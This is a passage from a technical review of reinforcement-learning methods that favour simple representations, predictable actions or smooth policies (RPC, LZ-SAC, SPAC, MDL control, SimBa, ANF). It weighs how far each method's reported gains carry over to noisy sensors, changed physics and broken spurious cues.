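These methods price each observation separately, even when it contains nothing new. On a straight road, a car's offset now is nearly the same as it was a moment ago, yet the controller incurs the full charge for it at every step. Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, proposed a method, RPC, that charges only for what the controller could not have predicted. It trains three networks together:

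- an encoder φ(z_t | s_t), which turns the current observation into a representation
- a latent model m(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}), which predicts that representation from the previous one and the last action
- a policy π(a_t | z_t), which chooses the action.

The aim is to maximise the expected return while keeping the mutual information between the whole sequence of observations and the whole sequence of representations below a limit C. Any distribution can take the place of q in the variational bound, so Eysenbach and colleagues used the latent model's prediction:

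I(s₁, s₂, …; z₁, z₂, …) ≤ E[Σ γᵗ (log φ(z_t | s_t) − log m(z_t | z_{t−1}, a_{t−1}))].

The right-hand side shrinks as the model's predictions improve. The first representation has no earlier one to predict it from, so its bits are measured relative to a standard normal distribution. The discount γ appears because the derivation assumes that an episode ends with probability 1 − γ at each step, after which the controller uses no more bits.

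Moving this limit into the reward gives

r̃ = r + λ[log m(z_{t+1} | z_t, a_t) − log φ(z_{t+1} | s_{t+1})],

where λ is the price per unit of information. The term with φ is the charge for encoding the new observation, and the term with m is a refund for the part that the model predicted.

Suppose z is a single number that encodes the gap to the car ahead, the reward is 1 and the price is 0.1 per bit. The encoder reports a mean of 1.0, and both the encoder and the model have a standard deviation of 0.5. For two such distributions, the average cost in nats is the squared difference between their means divided by 2σ², here 0.5:

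| Situation | Model's prediction | Cost | Adjusted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Steady traffic** | 0.8 | 0.04 / 0.5 = 0.08 nats = 0.12 bits | 0.99 |
| **The car ahead brakes hard** | 2.5 | 2.25 / 0.5 = 4.5 nats = 6.5 bits | 0.35 |
| **Either, with a fixed bell curve** | None | 0.82 nats = 1.18 bits | 0.88 |

Compared with the fixed bell curve, RPC gives a smaller penalty for steady traffic and a much larger one for sudden braking. A controller can therefore raise its adjusted reward by learning a representation that is easier to predict, or by changing its behaviour to avoid surprises, for example by staying further back.

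RPC trains on this adjusted reward with an actor-critic method based on SAC. Temporal-difference learning trains the critic, which receives the full observation because only the policy has to be simple. A single objective trains the other three networks to raise the critic's estimate and lower the information cost.

Nobody has to guess the right price, because the algorithm adjusts it to meet a chosen limit:

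log λ ← log λ − η(limit − average cost).

If the limit is 0.3 bits per step, the controller's average is 0.8 and η is 0.1, log λ rises by 0.05, which increases λ, the penalty per bit, by about 5%. When the average falls below the limit, λ falls too. λ starts at one millionth so that the controller can begin learning the task before the penalty becomes large.

### A guarantee for acting without observations

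The latent model can also replace the encoder. The policy then acts on predicted representations and receives no new observations, which is open-loop control. Eysenbach and colleagues proved a limit on how much return this loses:

expected open-loop return ≥ expected return with observations − R_max · √(C/2),

where R_max is the largest return that any run can earn. The proof compares how likely each possible run is with and without observations. The environment and the policy are the same in both cases, so the only difference comes from using m in place of φ. The divergence between the two distributions of runs is therefore the total information cost, which is at most C. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, converts that divergence into a limit on the difference in return. With this constant, the result also requires that returns are never negative, a condition that the lemma does not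 state.

C is the total for an episode, in nats. With γ = 0.99, an episode lasts 100 steps on average, so C is 100 times the cost per step:

| Cost per step | C | √(C/2) | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0002 nats | 0.02 | 0.1 | 10% of R_max |
| 0.002 nats | 0.2 | 0.32 | 32% of R_max |
| 0.02 nats | 2 | 1 | All of R_max |

The guarantee is uninformative at limits of 0.02 nats per step or higher, as Eysenbach and colleagues point out. The tightest limit they report for their robustness tests was 0.1 bits (0.07 nats) per step, more than three times that threshold. The case for RPC in practice therefore depends on its experiments.

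Another of their results, on generalisation, treats a random environment as a mixture of deterministic ones, each fixed by a string of b random bits. The probability that a policy's return in an observed environment differs from its average over the mixture by more than ε is at most (C + 1)/(2bε² − 1). With C = 2, b = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this bound is 3/19, or about 16%. Because the observed environment and the average come from the same mixture, the result doesn't cover a correlation that holds in training but not later.

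### What Robust Predictable Control achieved

RPC earned more reward than earlier bottlenecks under the same limit on bits. On Walker, a simulated two-legged robot, with 0.3 bits per observation, the average returns were:

| Method | Return |
|---|---|
| **RPC** | 3,562 |
| **Bottleneck with a recurrent network, which has a memory** | 1,978 |
| **Two bottlenecks that price each observation separately** | About 530 |

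RPC also did better on almost all of the other five tasks, two of which used images. These scores are from the tasks it was trained on, so they show that RPC uses information efficiently, not that it is robust.

Tighter limits also changed how the controllers behaved. In a driving simulator that rewarded speed, controllers with tighter limits overtook fewer cars. When the researchers banned overtaking, the controller left a longer gap to the car ahead. It used more bits whenever another car was within 15 metres, and it avoided this by staying more than 30 metres back. In a walking task, the controller used many more bits each time a foot touched the ground, and a tight limit led it to take longer steps.

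The robustness tests covered sensor failures, disturbed observations and changed physics:

| Disturbance | Simulated robot | Result |
|---|---|---|
| **Randomly dropped observations** | HalfCheetah and Walker | All methods did about equally well with none dropped, and RPC did best when many were |
| **Observations altered at every step to lower the return** | Ant, a four-legged robot | Policies that used fewer bits earned more |
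| **The robot pushed into a nearby bad state** | Ant | RPC withstood larger pushes than an uncompressed policy |
| **Heavier bodies or lower friction** | Ant | RPC lost less than an uncompressed policy |

In the dropped-observation test, RPC filled each gap with its latent model's prediction. It also beat ordinary policies paired with a separately trained model, so having a model was not enough to match RPC. RPC trains the policy to stay in states where its model is accurate.

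The results don't establish that robustness came from ignoring inputs. Ants that used 3 or more bits per step flipped over when pushed, while those that used fewer stayed upright. A calmer gait could explain this even if both groups relied on the same sensors. The tests of mass and friction also used much larger changes than earlier work, because ordinary reinforcement learning already coped with small ones.

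Controllers made robust in this way earn less reward in training. Eysenbach and colleagues name this as the method's main limitation and think it is probably unavoidable. For example, a driver who never overtakes arrives later, even on a quiet road where overtaking would be safe.

### Does the advantage hold up?

*Trajectory Entropy Reinforcement Learning for Predictable and Robust Control* (You, Wang and Liu, 2025) retested RPC while evaluating its own method, which rewards predictable actions. The paper rebuilt RPC on the same SAC code as the other methods and trained it with 20 random seeds on each of six simulated robot tasks. The rebuilt RPC scored below plain SAC on five of the tasks. Some differences were small, but on Humanoid Walk RPC scored 53 and SAC scored 317. The original RPC code scored below SAC on all six tasks.

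RPC did keep a slightly larger share of its score when conditions changed:

| Change | Share RPC kept | Share SAC kept |
|---|---|---|
| **Body mass halved** | 73.7% | 69.7% |
| **Body mass 1.5 times as large** | 78.7% | 73.2% |
| **Strongest action noise** | 90.7% | 89.1% |
| **Strongest observation noise** | 79.9% | 77.7% |

This result supports the direction of the original finding but suggests a much smaller benefit, at least for disturbances of this size. You et al. give no margins of error for these shares. RPC's score on Humanoid Walk also had little room to fall, which may have raised its average. In absolute terms, RPC was often the worse choice. Under moderate observation noise, it averaged 0.57 and SAC averaged 0.72, with scores scaled so that the best method on each task gets 1. A looser limit on bits might have narrowed that gap.

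Other studies found that penalising all information equally can remove useful information. *MInCo* (2025) analyses a similar term in world models, networks that learn to predict an environment. The term compares what the encoder extracts from an observation with what the model predicted, and it removes information about the observation whether or not the task needs it. *Observations Meet Actions* (2025) also states that strong compression improves robustness but may discard helpful heuristics.

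The effect also depends on the kind of limit. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (2026) compares two kinds on LIBERO, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. A hard cap on the number of visual tokens, the units in which the network receives an image, raised average success from 83.2% to 97.0%. The cap worked together with the written instruction, which determined what image information the tokens kept. The second kind, a variational bottleneck, lowered success with or without the cap.

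A bottleneck's position in the network also matters. Tomar, Islam and colleagues (2023) argue in *Ignorance is Bliss* that a bottleneck near the output does little to stop earlier layers from overfitting. Their method, InfoGating, learns a mask that replaces as much of the input image as possible with noise while still letting the network do its task. They tested it on a running robot with distracting backgrounds. With expert training data, average returns over three levels of distraction were 25 with no bottleneck, 57 with a variational bottleneck and 106 with the mask. With poorer data and the strongest distraction, the mask scored 3 and the variational bottleneck 6, so neither helped. Each result came from only three seeds.

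A more selective approach specifies what the representation must predict. *Distractor-Robust Reinforcement Learning via Variational Bisimulation* (Freed, Singh and Zadok, 2026) trains a fixed-capacity representation to predict the reward and the next representation. This method achieved the best results so far on the Distracting Control Suite, which adds irrelevant visual changes to robot tasks. The objective does not encourage the network to keep a distracting background, because the background does not help predict reward. However, it could preserve a spurious feature that helps predict reward during training.

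### Has anyone planted a cue and then broken it?

The RPC experiments removed observations, corrupted them or changed the robot's body. None of them trained a controller with a spurious cue that correlated with reward and then reversed the cue.

Igl and colleagues came closer, though with classifiers instead of controllers. In their training data, two patterns each identified an example's class, but only one of them also worked on the test data. Every network fitted the training data perfectly, so its test performance showed which pattern it had relied on. Networks with a variational bottleneck relied more on the pattern that also worked on the test data than networks with weight decay or dropout did, particularly when examples were few. The training-only pattern could come in many versions per class, and the network had to learn each one separately. This made it more like the memorised trees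 and signs than the shadow.

In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) tested whether robot policies follow written instructions or rely on a spurious visual cue. In training, each of two tasks had its own camera viewpoint, so a policy could identify the task from the viewpoint and ignore the instruction. The researchers then swapped the viewpoints, so a policy that had learned the shortcut went for the wrong object. Some models did this often, but SmolVLA, one of the smallest, never did, although all were trained on the same data.

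Gerigk and colleagues trained a second network to identify the task from the policy's visual features alone, while the policy's visual layers learned to make that difficult. This made the instruction a more dependable guide to the task than the visual features, and it often eliminated the shortcut, in simulation and on real robots. The method targets one kind of information, which the designer has to choose, rather than penalizing the total amount, so the policy is free to use the rest of the image.

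These policies learned from human demonstrations rather than from reward, and nobody appears to have run a comparable test on RPC. RPC's penalty on each bit of information does not necessarily favour the offset over the shadow.

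## Does rewarding regular action sequences make a controller robust?

Walking repeats the same few movements, so a robot can walk well using a sequence of actions that is easy to compress. Robust Predictable Control penalizes the information a controller takes from its observations, but a designer can instead penalize action sequences that are hard to compress. Controllers trained to act in regular patterns have often learned faster and earned more reward, but it is less clear that they cope better with distribution shift. Under sensor noise, the most successful of them kept almost the same share of its noise-free score as plain SAC did.

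### One formula, four costs

Saanum and colleagues start from a general objective, in which the agent maximises

E[Σ γᵗ(r_t − α·C_t)].

C_t is the complexity cost of the action at time t, and α sets its price. In SAC and two related algorithms, the cost compares the controller with a prior, which here means a guess about the next action that doesn't use the current state:

C_t = log π(a_t|s_t) − log prior(a_t).

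An action is expensive if the controller is much more likely to choose it than the prior is. Suppose a robot that can move in four directions has just gone up, right and up, and now goes right with probability 0.8. It goes right half the time overall, and a network that has learned its habits gives "right" a probability of 0.9 at this point:

| Algorithm | Prior | Prior probability of "right" | Cost |
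|---|---|---|---|
| **SAC** | All actions equally likely | 0.25 | 1.68 bits |
| **MIRACLE** | A learned distribution over single actions | 0.5 | 0.68 bits |
| **SPAC** | A learned prediction from the preceding actions | 0.9 | −0.17 bits |

The penalty's average over the controller's own choices is never negative, though it can be negative for a single action. SAC's objective normally includes only log π(a|s). The uniform prior adds the same constant at every step, so it doesn't change which controller is best when all episodes have the same length.

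Soft predictable actor-critic (SPAC) trains a transformer to predict the next action while the controller learns to be predictable. It penalizes the controller only for what an observation adds to the pattern of past actions. A robot that strictly alternates between left and right would therefore incur no penalty once the transformer had learned the pattern, even if the robot read its sensors before every move.

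The fourth algorithm, LZ-SAC, replaces the learned prediction with the LZ4 compressor. Its penalty is log π(a|s) plus the length the new action adds to the compressed sequence.

In a small grid where the shortest path alternated between up and right, the SAC agent took several different paths. MIRACLE went all the way up and then right, while the agents with sequence priors tended to take the alternating path.

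### Is SAC's entropy bonus a preference for simplicity?

SAC's cost can be called a complexity cost, even though it rewards randomness, because it limits the information a controller takes from its observations. With N possible actions, the average cost relative to the uniform prior is log N − H(A|S). The mutual information, H(A) − H(A|S), is never larger than this, because H(A) is at most log N. Lowering the cost therefore lowers an upper bound on the information.

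However, this ceiling can be far above the amount of information a controller takes from its observations. A robot that always moves right takes no information from its sensors, yet with four possible moves its SAC penalty is 2 bits per action, the highest possible average. A robot that moves uniformly at random has no penalty, although its actions are the hardest to compress. Saanum and colleagues note that a uniform prior can lead to discontinuous and unpredictable behaviour. The bonus therefore favours controllers that take few bits from their observations, but it works against action sequences that compress well.

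Even so, an entropy bonus may cause training to produce a simpler network. In *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025) used PPO to train controllers for two chaotic systems, the Lorenz equations and the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky equation. They trained ten controllers with each of five sizes of entropy bonus, including zero. The bonus shrank to zero over the first quarter of training, so all the controllers finished training on the same objective. The researchers then added noise to the observations and measured how much performance dropped compared with the noise-free case.

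In the Lorenz system, larger bonuses generally meant smaller losses. In the Kuramoto–Sivashinsky system, this held only up to a point, and the largest bonus made controllers less robust again. The product of the norms, or sizes, of the network's layers followed the same pattern in both systems. This product limits how steeply the controller's output can change with its input. The bonus may therefore help by steering training towards smoother functions, although the experiment shows only that robustness and the product changed together.

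*Complexity-Regularized Proximal Policy Optimization* uses "complexity" in another sense and rewards it. The method replaces PPO's entropy bonus with LMC complexity, which is the policy's entropy multiplied by its distance from the uniform distribution. This product is zero for both deterministic and fully random policies. For two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, it is 0.325 × 0.32 = 0.104. The bonus therefore discourages a controller from settling on one action too early without pushing it towards complete randomness. The paper calls the method robust because it works across a wide range of bonus sizes, which is different from robustness to distribution shift.

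### How the compressor sets the cost

In a simplified version of LZ4, each entry in the compressed record is either a new number or an instruction to go back some distance and copy a stretch of actions. If every entry takes 3 bytes, the cost of a ninth action depends on the first eight:

| First eight actions | Ninth action | Length before | Length after | Extra length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0.50 and −0.50, alternating** | 0.50 | 9 | 9 | 0 |
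| **0.50 and −0.50, alternating** | 0.12 | 9 | 12 | 3 |
| **0.50, −0.31, 0.07, 0.92, −0.64, 0.28, −0.85, 0.43** | 0.12 | 24 | 27 | 3 |

The compressed alternating sequence has three entries: 0.50, −0.50 and "go back two, copy six". Continuing the pattern only changes the six to a seven, so it adds no length. An action that breaks the pattern adds a new entry, as does every action in the irregular sequence. With α = 0.1, adding 3 to the length reduces the reward by 0.3.

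LZ4 finds only exact repeats, so the benefit depends on how finely the researchers round the actions. Saanum and colleagues tried several levels of rounding on three tasks. Very coarse rounding hid the difference between regular and irregular sequences, and with very fine rounding almost nothing repeated. Both extremes removed LZ-SAC's advantage over SAC, and rounding to two decimal places worked best on average.

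### Higher scores from regular behaviour

The main experiments covered eight simulated tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as walking, running and swimming, with five random seeds per agent. LZ-SAC learned faster than SAC, MIRACLE and Robust Predictable Control in most tasks and often finished with a higher score. At worst, it matched SAC. Reducing SAC's incentive to act randomly did not bring it up to the same level, so LZ-SAC's advantage did not come merely from acting less randomly.

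SPAC was strongest on two tasks but reached only about 75% of LZ-SAC's return in the hopping, running and walking tasks. It learned very regular movements, holding some joints still and switching others between two extremes. One difficulty is that the controller and the transformer keep adapting to each other, so the reward changes throughout training. SPAC learned faster and reached higher returns with a fixed transformer already trained on LZ-SAC's actions.

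Many of these tasks suit a preference for repetition, so Saanum and colleagues also tested LZ-SAC on three robot-arm tasks with little repetition. It reached higher success rates sooner than SAC, and often used a single smooth movement where SAC's movements were more convoluted. On six tasks with camera images, it averaged 601, compared with 546 for SAC and 560 for CURL, a method designed for learning from images. It scored highest on three of the six.

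The researchers measured efficiency by dividing each agent's return by the entropy of its actions in bits. SPAC had the highest return per bit in five of the original eight tasks, LZ-SAC in two and SAC in one. An agent can have a high return per bit with only a modest return if the entropy of its actions is very low.

Another test removed the observations. Each agent controlled the robot for its first 15 actions, and then its prior generated the rest of the episode from the actions so far. SPAC's transformer generally earned the most reward. Sequences generated from LZ4 came close to it in two running tasks, although LZ4 had not been trained on robots. In the swimming task, uniformly random actions beat the transformer when it was given 15 starting actions, but not when it was given 25. A few actions can therefore be enough to continue a regular gait, but the test didn't measure how well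 the controllers themselves handle faulty observations.

### The noise result

Saanum and colleagues tested this by adding random noise at seven levels to the observations in seven of the eight tasks. LZ-SAC earned the highest average return at every level, but it had also scored highest without noise. A better measure of robustness is the share of its noise-free score that each agent kept:

| Version of the paper | LZ-SAC | SAC |
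|---|---|---|
| **Preprint** | 28% | 30% |
| **Published version** | 20% | 17% |

In the preprint by Saanum and colleagues, SAC kept slightly more of its score under noise than LZ-SAC did (30% versus 28%), but in the published version LZ-SAC kept slightly more (20% versus 17%). Both versions conclude that the sequence prior made LZ-SAC more robust as well as better in general, but these shares give that conclusion little support. They would multiply the ratio of LZ-SAC's score to SAC's by 0.93 in the preprint and 1.18 in the published version. With five seeds, either difference could be chance, so LZ-SAC's lead under noise may mostly reflect its lead without noise.

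SPAC and MIRACLE lost a smaller share of their scores than either, but they started from lower scores. At the highest noise levels, SAC did about as well as they did. Their smaller losses are consistent with the idea that noise matters less when actions depend less on the state. They could also mean that a weaker controller has less performance to lose, since one that completely ignores its sensors loses nothing when noise is added to them.

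None of these tests broke a correlation, and there is reason to doubt that penalizing actions would help in a test that did. All four penalties depend only on the actions and their probabilities, so in the simulator they are the same whether the car steers by the lane offset or by the shadow. They could make the steering more regular, but they couldn't make the car use the offset instead of the shadow.

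### Predictable trajectories

Regular actions can still have unpredictable results, for example on ice. Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023), in *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, therefore penalize unpredictability in the states that follow. Their main motive is to make robots easier for people and other machines to anticipate. The agent maximises

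expected return − k · (entropy rate),

where the entropy rate is the average uncertainty about the next state, given the states so far, over a very long run.

This uncertainty comes partly from the controller's randomness and partly from the environment. Jarne Ornia and colleagues use only the environment's part, the uncertainty about the next state once the state and action are known, so that the reward does not depend on the whole policy. They prove that a deterministic controller that minimises this part also minimises the full entropy rate.

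In a fully deterministic environment, the substitute is zero for every controller, however erratic its movements. But the algorithm has to estimate the substitute from the errors of a learned model of the environment, so in practice it favours movements that the model predicts well.

In simulated robots, a small penalty made behaviour more predictable without an obvious loss of return, but a large one was costly. These averages are for deterministic controllers based on PPO:

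| Penalty k | Ant: return | Ant: entropy rate | Walker: return | Walker: entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 3,014 | 0.52 | 3,145 | 0.74 |
| **0.05** | 3,185 | 0.27 | 3,414 | −0.16 |
| **0.5** | 1,218 | −6.44 | 1,212 | −1.98 |

Entropy rates can be negative here because the states are continuous. The small gains at k = 0.05 are well within the spread between runs.

On a simulated highway, agents with the penalty slowed down and stopped overtaking. Their episodes lasted longer, and with k = 1 their average reward rose from 18.9 to 20.9. At a roundabout, where most of the unpredictability came from the roundabout itself, agents drove fast to get through it quickly. One of them earned 18.0, while less predictable agents earned up to 29.3. A preference for predictability can thus make a car more or less cautious, depending on where the uncertainty comes from.

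In a grid with a slippery area, agents trained with the penalty learned to take a longer, dry path. Avoiding unpredictable places may prevent some failures, but Jarne Ornia and colleagues did not test their controllers with noisier sensors, changed physics or broken correlations.

### A simple default for many tasks

A powerful enough sequence model could learn to predict very complicated behaviour, which would then incur little penalty. Saanum and colleagues therefore suggest also penalizing the description length of the sequence model. *Minimum Description Length Control* (Moskovitz, Kao and colleagues, 2023) applies a penalty of this kind to agents that learn several tasks. Each agent has a control policy, which acts, and a default policy, which stores habits that are useful across tasks.

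Their method follows the minimum description length principle, which prefers the hypothesis with the smallest total of

L(data | hypothesis) + L(hypothesis).

The first term is the number of bits needed to describe the data given the hypothesis, and the second is the number needed to describe the hypothesis. Here the hypothesis is the default policy, and the data are the actions of well-trained controllers. A default policy that takes 200 bits to describe, plus 300 for the actions given that policy, is better than one that takes 450 plus 100, because the total is 500 bits instead of 550.

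For each new task, the algorithm:

1. trains the control policy to earn reward while staying close to the default policy
2. stores examples of what the trained control policy does
3. retrains the default policy to imitate the stored examples from all tasks so far, with a penalty on the information in its weights.

*A Unified Theory of Dual-Process Control* (2022) treats both pressures as pressures to minimize description length. The control policy should be short to describe given the default policy, and the default policy should be short to describe on its own.

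The penalty matters because an unrestricted default can fit the last task too closely. In one test, agents learned to balance a pole that started upright and to swing one up from below. Agents with an unrestricted default never learned to swing the pole up if they had just learned to balance it. With the penalty, agents learned the hardest task better as they gained experience with other tasks.

Moskovitz and colleagues also reversed a cue in a grid of four rooms. The reward was in either the top left or the bottom right corner, and one input marked the correct corner. After 8,000 episodes, they made the input mark the wrong corner. On average over ten seeds, agents with the penalized default adapted faster than agents with an unrestricted one. The unrestricted default had copied the old rule, while the penalized default had learned to ignore the cue because the agent's position and last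 move were better predictors of its next move, which was usually towards the nearest door.

This comes closer to testing spurious features than adding sensor noise does, but it measures how quickly agents relearn, not how well they perform as soon as the cue reverses. The control policy still received the cue, and only the default policy ignored it. The default policy also dropped the cue because the cue predicted actions poorly on average, not because its link with reward was unreliable. It could have kept using a cue that predicted nearly every action, as the shadow does for the car.

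## Do networks and penalties that favour smooth functions generalise better?

A designer can favour smooth functions, whose outputs change gradually with their inputs, instead of limiting what a controller observes or how it acts. Networks designed with this aim learn simulated robot tasks better than plain networks, but the experiments measured performance only in the training tasks. In other studies that tested unfamiliar conditions, a penalty on sharply bending policies raised scores on new game levels, and some larger networks relied less on features that were useful only in their training levels.

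### How SimBa favours simple functions

SimBa is a network design that can replace the plain layered network in SAC, PPO and similar algorithms. Lee and colleagues built it from three parts, each meant to steer training towards simpler functions.

Observation normalisation rescales each input o to (o − μ)/σ, where μ and σ are the input's average and standard deviation so far. Suppose a joint's speed averages 2 with a standard deviation of 10, and its angle averages 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.1. A speed of 12 and an angle of 0.4 then both become 1. Without normalisation, the network might rely on the speed just because its values are larger.

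Residual blocks add a correction to their input instead of replacing it:

x_next = x + N(LayerNorm(x)),

where N is a small nonlinear network. If N outputs zero, x passes through unchanged. A stack of blocks therefore keeps a straight, linear path open from input to output, and the function bends only where N adds something. In a plain network, every hidden layer applies a nonlinear step to everything that passes through it.

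Layer normalisation rescales the network's activations to a standard size at the start of each block and before the output. This stops a few very large activations from causing erratic actions or value estimates.

Lee and colleagues tested these parts on simulated humanoids and dogs, in tasks with a maximum return of about 1,000. Residual connections alone added 50 points to a plain network's return, layer normalisation alone added 150, and the full design added 550. On three humanoid tasks, SAC with a plain network got worse as the researchers widened it to 17 million parameters, while SAC with SimBa kept improving.

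### Does simplicity explain the gains?

The simplicity score here is the Fourier measure, computed on untrained networks. Across 12 designs of about 4.5 million parameters each, its correlation with return was 0.54, and among the designs with observation normalisation it was 0.79. Eight of the 12 were intermediate steps between the plain network and SimBa, so a SimBa component that raised return for a reason other than simplicity could also have produced this correlation.

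Observation normalisation doesn't fit the pattern. Removing it raised SimBa's simplicity score but sharply reduced its return. Lee and colleagues suggest that the score doesn't reflect the benefit of normalisation because it is computed on evenly spread inputs, whereas a robot's real readings are not evenly spread. That may be right, but it still leaves the score unable to measure the benefit of one of the design's most important parts.

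Another explanation for SimBa's higher returns is that it keeps the network able to learn. In plain networks, many neurons stopped responding to almost any input during training, and internal values grew large. SimBa reduced both problems. Yang and colleagues also improved SAC with Fourier features, which make rapidly varying functions easier to learn. If favouring smooth functions and favouring rapidly varying ones can both raise returns, a higher return is weak evidence that smoothness caused it.

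The gains from size also came mainly from the critic. Enlarging the actor, which is the controller itself, tended to lower performance.

SimBa's successors put more emphasis on stable training than on simplicity. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) introduced SimbaV2 in *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. SimbaV2 rescales the network's weight vectors to length 1 after every update, and also rescales its internal features to length 1. Its critic predicts a distribution of returns instead of a single average. Across 57 control tasks, SimbaV2 averaged a normalised score of 0.892, compared with 0.780 for SimBa and 0.554 for SAC with a plain network. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) adapted the approach to camera images in *V-Simba*. Their network matched or beat leading methods on 29 tasks, with 5.0 million parameters compared with 7.2 million in a widely used older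 design.

The SimBa and SimbaV2 experiments did not add sensor noise, alter a robot's physics after training or break a correlation. Both papers say their designs reduce overfitting, but they mostly use the term to mean that an agent fits its early experience too closely to keep learning from later experience.

### A penalty on bends in the policy

Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to PPO and tested it on new levels. The penalty is λ times the policy's effective degree, which is higher when the output bends sharply along lines between observations.

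During training, the algorithm runs the policy at only four points on each line and fits a cubic curve to the outputs. If y lists the four outputs and T holds the values of the Chebyshev polynomials at the four points, the fitted coefficients are

c = (TᵀT)⁻¹Tᵀy.

Each coefficient is a weighted sum of the outputs, so a small change in an output changes it by a known amount. The slope of the effective degree, Σ k·|c_k|, with respect to c_k is k times the sign of c_k. The chain rule combines the two:

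slope with respect to y = T(TᵀT)⁻¹(k·sign(c_k), for k = 0 to 3).

Ordinary backpropagation then carries this slope back to the policy's weights. In practice, the algorithm adds a small constant to the diagonal of TᵀT to keep the calculation stable when the points lie close together.

For example, suppose the probability of steering left jumps from 0.1 to 0.9 halfway along the line. With the four points at the standard Chebyshev positions, c₁ = 0.52, c₂ = 0 and c₃ = −0.22, so the effective degree is 1.17. If the penalty could change the outputs directly, one step of size 0.1 would have this effect:

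| Point on the line | Probability of left | Slope of the penalty | Probability after the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.10 | 0.11 | 0.09 |
| **2** | 0.10 | −1.58 | 0.26 |
| **3** | 0.90 | 1.58 | 0.74 |
| **4** | 0.90 | −0.11 | 0.91 |

The step turns the jump into a slope and cuts the effective degree to 0.67. In training, the reward counteracts this smoothing wherever the jump is useful.

Zhang and colleagues applied their smoothness penalty only to the actor. They wanted similar observations to lead to similar actions, but expected a good critic to need sharp jumps in value, for instance at the edge of a cliff. SimBa uses a smooth architecture for both the actor and the critic, and enlarging the critic improved its performance most.

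The agents trained on 500 fixed levels of each of four Procgen games and then played unseen levels, with three random seeds per game. With the penalty, PPO reached higher final scores on the unseen levels in Dodgeball, Fruitbot and StarPilot, and learned faster in Jumper. Zhang and colleagues published learning curves only for the unseen levels, so the penalised agents may have learned the games better in general, without a smaller gap between their scores on training and unseen levels. They also did not compare the penalty with others, such as weight decay.

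Their image classifiers provide some evidence about stronger shifts. Fine-tuning a large pretrained model with the penalty raised its accuracy from 81.35% to 82.19% on ordinary test photographs. On five altered test sets, including one made of sketches, average accuracy rose from 53.69% to 55.29%. In a separate experiment, the benefit disappeared when the lines ran between images of random pixels instead of real photographs, so smoothness near real data seems to matter.

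A correlation that held in training may still hold in new Procgen levels, and in one of the paper's tests, classifiers trained with the penalty still relied on a simple shortcut.

### Features that work only in the training levels

Song and colleagues did break a correlation. They kept a task's physics and reward fixed and built each observation from a stable part and a changing part:

observation = (W_c·s, W_θ·s).

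Here s is the state, the matrix W_c is the same in every level, and W_θ is a new random matrix for each level. A controller can act on either part within a level, but a rule based on the W_θ part fails in a new level.

Their equations for a simple one-step problem show how a controller comes to use both W_c·s and W_θ·s. If it starts with all its weights at zero and trains on a single level, gradient descent increases its reliance on both equally, so half of each correction comes from each term. In a new level, the half from W_c·s is still right, but the half from W_θ·s is close to random. More gradient descent on the same level cannot fix this, because the training error is already zero.

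In a longer linear control problem, the stable part had 100 numbers and the changing part had 1,000. The generalisation gap grew roughly with the square root of the size of the changing part. Song and colleagues then added linear layers to the controller, which shrank the gap even though the layers did not let the controller represent anything new. Widening a two-layer controller also shrank the gap. The overall matrix from observations to actions also had smaller weights. Song and colleagues call this implicit regularisation, a preference that comes from the training process without an added penalty.

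The results were less uniform with nonlinear networks, which PPO trained on 10 levels per task. Extra layers helped in CartPole with one type of neuron, and extra width helped in Swimmer with a different type. In HalfCheetah, extra layers could make training fail.

Another test showed convolutional networks only the changing part, so they could succeed only by memorising each level:

| Network | Parameters | Levels it could memorise |
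|---|---|---|
| **NatureCNN** | 600,000 | 30, but not 50 |
| **IMPALA** | 622,000 | 2, but not 5 |
| **IMPALA-LARGE** | 823,000 | Fewer than 2 |

The networks that memorised less also generalised better in CoinRun. NatureCNN and IMPALA are almost the same size, so IMPALA's residual blocks probably matter more here than its extra parameters. Making standard image networks larger did not reliably help either. After training on 100 CoinRun levels, residual networks with 50, 101 and 152 layers all earned the full 10 points in training, but 5.5, 5.0 and 5.5 on test levels.

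Removing a misleading feature can help as much as changing the network. In *Sonic*, agents that saw only the scoreboard and timer could still reach the training target of 5,000 points. Covering both during training raised NatureCNN's test score from 1,052 to 1,141 and IMPALA's from 1,130 to 1,250, with a spread between runs of about 40. Switching from NatureCNN to IMPALA without covering them gained 78 points, less than the 89 and 120 points that covering them gained for the two networks.

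Parameter count is therefore a poor measure of how simple a learned controller is. Penalising parameter count in the linear problem would have removed the layers that reduced overfitting.

### Networks that disconnect noisy inputs

Deleting connections can still help when it changes which inputs a network uses. *Automatic Noise Filtering with Dynamic Sparse Training in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Grooten, Sokar and colleagues, 2023) added inputs of pure random noise to four simulated robot tasks, with noise making up as much as 99% of the observation. At that level, HalfCheetah had 1,700 inputs instead of 17.

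Their method, ANF, begins by deleting a random 80% of the connections from the inputs to the first hidden layer. Every 1,000 steps, it removes the weakest 5% of the remaining connections and adds the same number at random. A new connection to a useful input tends to grow stronger and survive, while one to a noise input tends to stay weak. Over time, connections shift from the noise inputs to the useful ones.

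The researchers combined ANF with SAC and with TD3, another actor-critic algorithm, and ran five seeds per setting. These are TD3's results when 90% of the inputs were noise:

| Network | Humanoid: return | Humanoid: actor parameters | HalfCheetah: return | HalfCheetah: actor parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Fully connected** | 817 | 1,032,448 | 9,453 | 110,592 |
| **ANF** | 4,968 | 262,400 | 11,086 | 75,776 |
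| **ANF with 95% of all connections deleted** | 4,806 | 51,622 | 8,358 | 5,529 |

Ordinary SAC and TD3 reach about 4,500 on Humanoid without any noise inputs, so ANF removed almost all the harm those inputs caused. A version that deleted connections at random and never replaced them did better than the full network but clearly worse than ANF. ANF kept its lead when Grooten and colleagues made the noise up to 16 times as large and, in another test, when they gave it the same distribution as the real inputs.

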